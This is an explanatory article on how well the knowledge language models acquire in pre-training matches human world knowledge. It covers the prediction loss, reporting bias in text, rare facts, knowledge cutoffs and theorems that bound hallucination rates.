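# Whether the knowledge language models gain in pre-training matches human world knowledge

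## What it means for a model's knowledge to match ours

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of its development, it processes a very large collection of writing. By the end, its weights (the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) hold a great deal of information about the world. Some of this information appears in encyclopaedias, such as capitals and dates of birth. Some is too obvious to appear there, such as the fact that teachers buy laptops and not the other way round. The usual name for all of it is world knowledge, and it covers facts, objects and ordinary events, including what is possible, usual or absurd.

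Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) write in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that pre-training distils a wealth of world knowledge into a model's weights but "cannot guarantee the consistency of these representations with human world knowledge". This claim appears in the paper's closing remarks on ethics and reads as a general caution. The paper's experiments do not test it; they compare the probabilities that three models assign to plausible and implausible sentences.

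Kauf and colleagues use "distil" loosely, to mean that knowledge in the text ends up in the weights in some condensed form. In machine learning, distillation normally means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

### Learning by prediction

In pre-training, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token. As *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes, the program then sends an error signal back through the network to update the weights. It repeats this process across the whole corpus.

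The loss measures the size of the error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A sentence that states a fact is more useful here, such as "Australia's capital is Canberra". In this example, each word counts as one token and the probabilities are invented. The model gives "capital" a probability of 0.05 after "Australia's", "is" 0.5 after "Australia's capital", and "Canberra" 0.6 after "Australia's capital is". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 0.69 and 0.51. Their average, 1.40, is the loss on the sentence, excluding the first word because nothing comes before it. Most of the loss comes from "capital",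 but failing to predict that word doesn't show a lack of knowledge, since many words can follow "Australia's".

For *n* predicted tokens the general formula is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the token that came next, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Take away the minus sign and the averaging, and the result is the log probability of the sentence, which in the example is −4.20. A log probability is never above zero, and a higher one means that the model's training makes the sentence more expected. Kauf and colleagues use log probabilities to estimate how plausible a sentence is according to a model, with the warning that the length of a sentence and the frequency of its words also move the figure.

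A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more similar questions. Developers therefore usually add instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests and answer questions. Raschka says that pre-training gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model access it, which is fair as a first approximation. The claim about guarantees covers only the pre-training stage, whereas a chatbot's reply reflects every stage of its development.

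Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied methods of modern AI still mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. With the essay, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used these to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own program code, so they are good evidence that models are getting better at prediction but no evidence about their knowledge of facts such as capitals or birthdays.

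### What the loss leaves out

The formula does not depend on whether the text is true. If another document in the corpus mistakenly says "Australia's capital is Sydney", and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that word is 1.61. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, making "Sydney" more probable after those words.

Suppose the phrase continues with "Canberra" three times in four and "Sydney" once in four, and the surrounding text doesn't distinguish the two cases. The average loss on the last word is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75 and "Sydney" 0.25. A model that gave "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 1.16, about twice as high. Mahowald and colleagues find it unsurprising that models produce false statements, since the training objective makes "no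 reference to the underlying factual correctness" of a continuation. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that create false beliefs in their users, makes the same distinction between mimicking text and modelling the world.

The formula also leaves out human beliefs, except those people wrote down. It does not compare a model's answers with one another either, because each term in the sum covers a single context. A model might put "Canberra" after "Australia's capital is" and "Sydney" after "The seat of Australia's government is". The loss would reflect each departure from the text but add no penalty for the contradiction. When a model's answers do agree with one another, it is because the same weights serve every context and the text itself mostly agrees.

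The pre-training objective has no term for truth, but it can still teach a model many facts. Most sentences about the capital of Australia name Canberra, and a model that has stored this fact predicts them better than one that has not. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by changing pre-training, accepts that the objective forces a model to absorb factual knowledge, but argues that the model also absorbs the biases of the corpus, above all the very unequal frequency with which different facts appear.

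Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor correct solutions when wrong ones are equally frequent. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50 percent.

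When the errors were random, the largest of Krestnikov's four main models, with 86 million weights, favoured the correct solution 59 percent of the time. The three smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the correct solution's share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. So the training objective favoured truth slightly over random errors but not over consistent ones. The exception was a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. The models favoured the correct solution over that one, and he has no tested explanation for it. These models are tiny beside commercial ones and were tested on mathematics, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for larger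 models or for subjects such as geography. The contrast is still suggestive, because a popular myth is a consistent error that many people make in the same way.

### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

In the claim by Kauf and colleagues, "consistency" means agreement between a model and people. Other researchers use the word differently. In some mathematical work, a "consistent" model is one that never produces an invalid statement. When Mahowald and colleagues call models' outputs inconsistent, they mean that the same request in different words can produce different responses. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

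Factual accuracy is how well a model's statements match the facts. Agreement with human judgement is how closely a model's ratings or rankings follow people's. Self-consistency is how well a model's answers agree with one another across wordings, languages, repeated tries and the two directions of a fact (for example, from a country to its capital and from the capital back to the country).

A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital every time, however the question is worded, is self-consistent but wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a model was neither consistent nor correct. On three separate occasions, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Agreement with human judgement is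 hardly relevant here, since very few people have a view on the date.

A model cannot both be accurate about a popular myth and agree with the people who believe it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then a leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis. That is false, but many people believe it. The researchers also asked different sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied, "You smash a mirror," and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high probability given the training text. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the concept is still relevant, since imitative falsehoods cannot be corrected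 simply by fitting the text more closely.

A model that is always accurate on questions with a single right answer must also be self-consistent on them, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. But a self-consistent model can still be wrong, as in the Sydney example. Researchers can therefore use contradictions to catch errors without knowing the right answer, but the absence of contradictions is little evidence that the model's answers are right.

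### Whose knowledge?

People's beliefs about teachers and laptops are similar enough to treat as one body of knowledge, but on other subjects people disagree more. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used the judgements of 2,046 people on 4,407 statements, each rated by about 23 people. Of those who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89 percent agreed, and all of them expected most other people to agree. Of the 21 who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. A model that rejects the second statement disagrees with the majority but agrees with nearly half of the people asked.

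A researcher who wants to say that a model matches human knowledge thus has to choose a measure of that knowledge. Kauf and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 7, averaged over the participants. Nguyen and colleagues take the majority verdict on each statement and test both whether the model agrees with the statement and whether it correctly predicts that most people would. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with the line about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. Knowing what people believe is a different kind of match from believing it, and for myths we would surely want a model to do only the first.

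Lin and colleagues chose literal truth instead. On their standard, a claim that holds only within a tradition, such as one about the personalities of people born under Libra, counts as false. This standard doesn't depend on how many people believe a claim, but someone still has to decide which answers are true. An outside checker who was given 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, disagreed with the researchers about which answer was true on 7 percent. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's own mistakes. People disagree more on tests of common sense. Audits that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

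### How much the claim asserts

Taken literally, the claim that pre-training cannot guarantee a match is weak. One stored falsehood is enough to make it true, even if pre-training usually produces a match, and hardly anyone who has used a language model would dispute it. In their next sentence, Kauf and colleagues go further and conclude that one should not expect models to generate statements that are consistent with human world knowledge. That does not follow from the lack of a guarantee, since passengers reasonably expect a train to arrive even though no timetable guarantees it. The paper's own experiments are also evidence against the conclusion, because the models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in most pairs.

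Low scores also need careful interpretation. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 was truthful on 58 percent of their questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. But they wrote the questions to prompt models to repeat myths, and more than half of the set was what remained after they removed questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The result shows that models made this kind of error, but it is weak evidence of how often they would have made it on ordinary questions.

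Researchers have used several methods to study how common mismatches are and where they cluster. Some analyse the training text, prove how often a model fitted to it must err, or train models on chosen facts to see the effects. Others compare models' judgements with people's, examine models' internal activity, reword questions to see whether the answers change, extract models' stored facts in bulk, or test remedies.

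## What the training text records and leaves out

Pre-training fits a model to its corpus, so omissions and errors in the corpus can end up in the model. Researchers can look for these before training by counting what the text contains.

### What writers don't mention

Writers mention murder far more often than breathing. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Reporting bias is the paper's term for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

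Real-world counts exist for traffic accidents, though not for hugs. Gordon and Van Durme compared American crash figures for 2006 with the number of times the web text mentions each kind of crash. The last column below divides the number of mentions by the crash figure.

| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
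| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the ratios are rough. Still, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, which is too large a difference for mismatched dates to explain.

Gordon and Van Durme's explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't write about "the man with two legs", because readers assume he has two. People also prefer to write about what interests them, so a report of a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. Some knowledge rarely needs stating at all. For example, children learn before they can talk that an object can't be in two places at once.

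A model that fitted this text closely would give "late" a much higher probability than "on time" after "she was". This would predict the text well but overestimate how often people are late. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates the general problem with a coin. If a text establishes that someone reports every toss, the probability of the word "heads" should match the coin's bias, but without that assurance it may also reflect which results people bother to report. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) offers reporting bias as one possible explanation for why models have trouble distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, since writers mention unlikely events precisely because they are unlikely.

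### Green bananas

Colour is a convenient way to test whether models inherit the bias, because people can easily supply the right answers. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours. They also counted colour words in Google's corpus of scanned books, where "green banana" is 332 percent more frequent than "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word before 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and before 20.3 percent of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars.

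For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the colour that books mention most often with the object was correct only 43.9 percent of the time. The best models from three families released in 2019, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, did no better than this simple count, scoring between 34.3 and 42.9 percent. Their colour rankings were also closer to those in the text than to people's rankings.

Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with five worked examples per prompt. On the objects with one typical colour, the smallest GPT-3 scored 19.7 percent, the largest GPT-3 82.3 percent and the largest PaLM 80.8 percent. Across all the objects, as PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion weights, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation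 with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The scanned books are not the text these models learned from, but Liu and colleagues doubt that the difference between corpora could explain a rise to 80 percent.

By 2026 some models relied too much on the typical colours of objects. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested models that accept images on colourless pictures of objects. GPT-5 and three other models reported a colour in 15 to 25 percent of cases, while people and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

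### How text reveals what it doesn't state

A model could learn that bananas are yellow even from text that mentions green ones more often, partly because sentences can reveal facts that writers take for granted, as Gordon and Van Durme had already pointed out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Similarly, "a green banana" suggests that the colour is worth mentioning. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may also use words such as "most", which writers are less likely to use with an unusual colour.

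Reporting bias also distorts proportions more than it removes facts. In Gordon and Van Durme's web text, phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" appear 18.5 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" appear 47,216 times. That ratio badly misrepresents how many people have each organ, but nearly every "my spleen" presupposes that the speaker has one, so a model still has plenty of examples from which to learn that people have spleens.

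Mahowald and colleagues argue more broadly that people convey much of their everyday and scientific knowledge through language, so a model can learn it from language. They consider it an open question how much of that knowledge the text contains. The evidence on physical properties is mixed but mostly encouraging. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tested whether models' internal representations could predict properties of objects, for example that a rose is red and smells sweet. Models trained on both images and text were only slightly better than models trained on text alone. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), BERT, an old text-only model, had the best score on a test of sensory contrasts, but that score was only 72 percent, far from mastery. Most models did worse on visual words than on words for the other senses.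 The paper compares this with research on people blind from birth, who learn some visual properties through language, though they can also touch and hear.

But scale has not fixed every omission. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on images with captions. People rarely write captions that count things, locate one object relative to another, mention what is absent or say what happened before or after. The paper estimates that in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images, only 0.1 percent of captions describe spatial relations and another 0.1 percent use negation. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

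They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with different numbers of weights and amounts of training data. Greater scale did not improve scores on questions about space or time, but it helped very slightly with negation and somewhat with counting. On negation the models scored 11 to 16 percent, where guessing would give 25, because they tended to ignore the word "not" and pick a caption naming something the object did have. Leading commercial models from 2024 did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98 percent on space and 65 percent on negation. The training data for these commercial models are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from size.

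Kamath and colleagues also tested the cause by having people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With instructions from an existing dataset, two captions in 100 used negation and two described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the counts rose to 52 and 44. So people could easily have supplied the missing information but had no reason to. This is good evidence about captions, but OpenCLIP learns by matching images with captions rather than by predicting the next word. Captions are also much shorter than most web pages, so a text-only model has many more chances to come across an obvious fact.

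### Facts that few documents mention

Most facts are obscure, so a corpus contains few documents about them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognises names of people, places and things. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

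The counts of relevant documents are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some of it. But a causal link between the number of documents and a model's accuracy is likely. When the researchers deleted all the documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch, its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents. Rare facts also don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents.

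Adding another large web corpus would have limited benefit. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that the same facts tended to be common in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They also estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts, but they extrapolated from 2022 models, and later models differ from those in many ways besides size.

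In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose entire training corpus is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about names that appear exactly once in the corpus and names that appear very often. The model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 54 percent of the questions about the rare names and 87 percent of those about the frequent ones. The model with 32 billion weights correctly answered 68 and 92 percent. The larger model improved more on the rare names, but a gap of 24 points remained.

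Random guessing among four options would score 25 percent, but informed guessing does better. The same two models scored about 33 and 44 percent on questions about events after their release, even though Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models could answer without options. Models therefore seem to retain something from a single appearance in the corpus, although the search matched exact names and so would have missed a paraphrase. Ye and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to recall rather than storage. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on some models' errors from the share of facts that a corpus states only once.

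A corpus also records only a selection of facts. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story that Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense for computers, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its database were.

### False and fictional text

Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences. From a collection of books, news, blogs and Wikipedia, it extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the 126 may come from fiction or mistaken writers, and others from Knext's extraction errors.

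The majority is right in this case, but repetition is weak evidence that a claim is true. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of Knext's claims, people gave higher acceptability ratings to claims it had found at least twice than to claims it had found once, but further repetition made almost no difference. One reason repetition is weak evidence is that people copy one another. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which is false no matter how many pages repeat it. Krestnikov's small models failed to reject this kind of consistent error.

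Gordon and Van Durme note that a system can draw general knowledge from realistic fiction, but that it would be a mistake to take particular facts from it. A detective novel's characters are invented, for example, but it is usually accurate in showing that detectives question witnesses and that people need keys to open locked doors.

### Text from different years

A document can also be correct when its author writes it and wrong a year later. The Tokyo Olympics were due to take place in 2020, but in March of that year the organisers postponed them to 2021. A filter that removed only text that was wrong when written would keep both the earlier articles that give 2020 as the date and the later ones that give 2021.

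If nothing in the surrounding text indicates when the author was writing, the two years differ only in how often they appear, as Canberra and Sydney did. The model gives the older answer if more people wrote it down. It can also wrongly give the newer one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes the question of which year the Games were scheduled for as of 2019. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because it has also learned from later documents. A date in the text helps a model tell the two apart, and the same paper cites 2022 work in which models trained on timestamped text learned to associate facts with times.

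Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a model encodes facts as they stood at the latest date in its data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt that. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is calculated from the loss and is lower when a model predicts a text better. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

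RedPajama, an open model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80 percent of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of it was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers rely on. A 2023 Common Crawl release still contains many pages with text from years earlier, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ only slightly.

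Models trained on another corpus, the Pile, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the corpus's Wikipedia copy. The Pile included that copy three times. When researchers removed the duplicates and trained again, the effective cutoff moved earlier. Model size did not affect the date. These results measure how well models predict the wording of articles, most of which stays the same from month to month, so they do not establish that RedPajama would answer a question with the facts of 2019.

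Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped. The average for xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. The average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, though they give its stated cutoff as July 2024. When they asked these two models for their cutoffs, Grok-4 gave a date a year too early and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, so a model's own answer is poor evidence of its cutoff. Some models also have no official date to check. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists September 2024 for GPT-5 but found no date for DeepSeek-V3.2.

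Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suspect a later round of training on less data. Another possible factor is that people keep writing about an event for years, so any corpus has had little time to accumulate documents about the most recent events. The model declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period, which makes it hard to tell missing knowledge from caution.

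Tests go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual accuracy and found that a considerable portion of their questions were outdated. A model with newer information can lose marks for giving the correct answer.

### From text to model

Corpus counts measure the evidence available to a model, but not what the model will learn from it. The clearest example is the colour test, where the smallest GPT-3 named the right colour for a fifth of the single-colour objects and the largest for four-fifths, even though models in the same family usually share their training text.

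Counts also don't capture differences between equally common facts. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) estimated how many similar passages were in a model's training data and compared passages with similar totals. The more ambiguous a passage was about what came next, the worse the model's predictions were. The paper also found exceptions among rare passages, on some of which the two models it compared agreed closely.

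The order in which a model processes its training text may also affect the knowledge it gains. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained an ALBERT model and tested it at regular intervals with incomplete sentences such as "The native language of [X] is [Y]". Its scores generally improved, but for some types of fact they rose and fell, and the finished model did not always score highest. Chiang and colleagues infer that the model was forgetting text it had processed long before. ALBERT is tiny by current standards, and the knowledge of larger models may fluctuate less, but a count of documents would not capture any effect of their order.

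## Proofs that a model fitted to text will make errors

Counting documents shows which facts a model has little chance of learning. Researchers have also proved that certain kinds of model must produce false statements, even when every sentence of the training text is true. Some of the proofs give a minimum error rate. All of them rely on simplifying assumptions, which limit what they imply about real models.

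### Facts the corpus leaves out

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having processed that statement.

Any corpus omits many arbitrary facts. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source would state a fact that the corpus does not contain. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it from the corpus alone, by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of documents.

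Suppose ten documents each mention one birthday. Eight give Einstein's, and the other two give the birthdays of two people who appear nowhere else. The estimated chance that the next document will give a new birthday is then two in ten. To see why, imagine that each of the ten documents in turn had arrived last. It would have added a new birthday only if it was one of the two about obscure people, which is two cases out of ten, and the next document has about the same chance of adding one. Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the margin of error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of documents.

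The facts that appear once thus provide an estimate of those that don't appear at all. The theorems that use this estimate do not imply that a model forgets whatever it has processed only once.

### Why a calibrated model must guess

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to statements. If a model is calibrated, the statements to which it gives a probability of, say, one in a million have an average frequency of one in a million in the source, and the same holds for every other probability. Pre-training pushes a model toward calibration. In the example of Australia's capital, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the frequencies in the text.

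The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each states at most one fact and that all of these facts are true. It also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that the corpus gives no reason to think one missing statement likelier to be true than another. The model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99 percent of training sets,

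$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The "share seen once" estimates the missing mass, and "miscalibration" measures how far the model is from perfect calibration. Suppose a corpus contains a million posts about people's lunches, half of them stating a fact that appears only once, and there are a billion false statements for every true one. The third term is then negligible and the fourth is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 49.3 percent of the time.

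The formula holds because a model that matches the source must give some probability to statements missing from the corpus. About half of what the source would produce next is missing, so the model must give these statements about half of its probability. Very few of them are true, and the model cannot distinguish those from the rest, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala show that a much higher minimum cannot be proved under these assumptions. They describe a model that mostly repeats facts from its corpus but sometimes produces a random unseen statement, at a rate equal to the share of facts seen once. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with simple word-sequence models and with examples placed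 in the prompts of larger models, and their results supported it.

The theorem does not explain every common error. When Kalai and Vempala wrote, models were notorious for inventing books and articles. But publications usually appear in many places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages, so the share that appears only once in the training text should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for these errors, such as too little room in the weights to store so many titles.

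### Is this output valid?

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". They did this by comparing the task of producing valid outputs with the task of recognising them, and reasoned that a model that can't tell valid outputs from errors will produce errors.

The recognition task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid outputs, sampled from the same source as the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test without any further training. If it gives an item a probability above a certain threshold, the item counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is

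$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

On the left, err is the probability that the model produces an error. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly, $|V|$ is the number of valid outputs, and $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The last term, $\delta$, is a rough measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the source text that has a probability above a threshold of $1/|E|$ and the same share for the model's own output.

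An output is "favoured" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Half the test items are errors and half come from the source text, so $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equals the share of errors that are favoured plus the share of the source text that is not.

- Every favoured error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors that the model favours is no larger than the total probability it gives them.
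- The share of the source text that the model does not favour is at most $\delta$ larger than the share of its own output that it does not favour. That part of its output consists of unfavoured errors and unfavoured valid outputs. There are at most $|V|$ of the latter, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$.

Adding these up, $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$, which is the theorem rearranged.

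For example, a question about a person's birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years and the option of saying "I don't know". Suppose that 20 percent of birthday questions concern people whose birthday is not in the corpus, and that the model knows all the other birthdays. For an unknown person, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies only the correct dates, which make up half of the test items about unknown people. It classifies all items about other people correctly, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10 percent. $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364, or 0.3 percent, and $\delta$ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 19.7 percent. The actual rate is 20 percent of 364/365, or just over 19.9 percent.

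Nobody knows what share of questions will concern birthdays missing from the training data, but the share that appear in it exactly once provides an estimate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20 percent of them. The formal version measures this as a share of mentions rather than people, as in the example with Einstein. The theorem subtracts a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. With a billion training examples the minimum error rate is 18.9 percent, less $\delta$, but with a million it is 7.7 percent, so the result is informative only for large corpora.

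These figures assume that the training text contains no errors, so the mistakes come from what the text omits. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates from a realistic corpus, which contains falsehoods that a model can copy.

They also give a reason to expect a small $\delta$ after pre-training. Suppose the favoured outputs make up 80 percent of the source text but only 70 percent of what the model produces. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would then reduce the loss. Training reduces the loss, so it should already have closed most of such a gap. Real models seem to fit this account. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

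The theorem also covers errors caused by a model's design rather than by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

### Models that escape the bound

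A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", or by only repeating documents from an error-free corpus. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

These models are consistent with the theorem because they are badly calibrated. If "I don't know" makes up 5 percent of the source text and all of a model's output, $\delta$ is 95 percent and the bound is uninformative. Such models also predict text very poorly, so pre-training would not produce them. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, though they argue that errors persist through later training partly because tests reward guessing. Kalai and Vempala had also warned against interpreting their result to mean that hallucination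 is inevitable.

Poor calibration alone does not let a model avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the model must also stop producing anything new. They define a model as innovating if it gives any nonzero probability to statements outside its corpus. Their theorem keeps two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that truths are rare and that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from falsehoods, but it does not require calibration. If there are at most *K* facts and $|U|$ unseen statements, the probability that an innovating model hallucinates is at least $1 - K/|U|$. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, this lower bound is 99.9999 percent.

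At most *K* of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be, so any unseen statement that the model might produce has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. With the same numbers, Das and Srivastava's formula implies a probability of at least 99 percent that at least 99.99 percent of the model's new statements are false. Changing how the model distributes its probability doesn't help, because most of the statements are false if it spreads the probability over many, and a single statement that gets a lot of it is almost certainly false.

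The size of the corpus does not appear in these formulas. A second bound in Kalai and Vempala's paper relies on the same two assumptions about truths and falsehoods as Das and Srivastava's theorem. That bound weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that continues to innovate. More data can still help indirectly by reducing the missing mass, which lets a calibrated model innovate less. But progress may be slow because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

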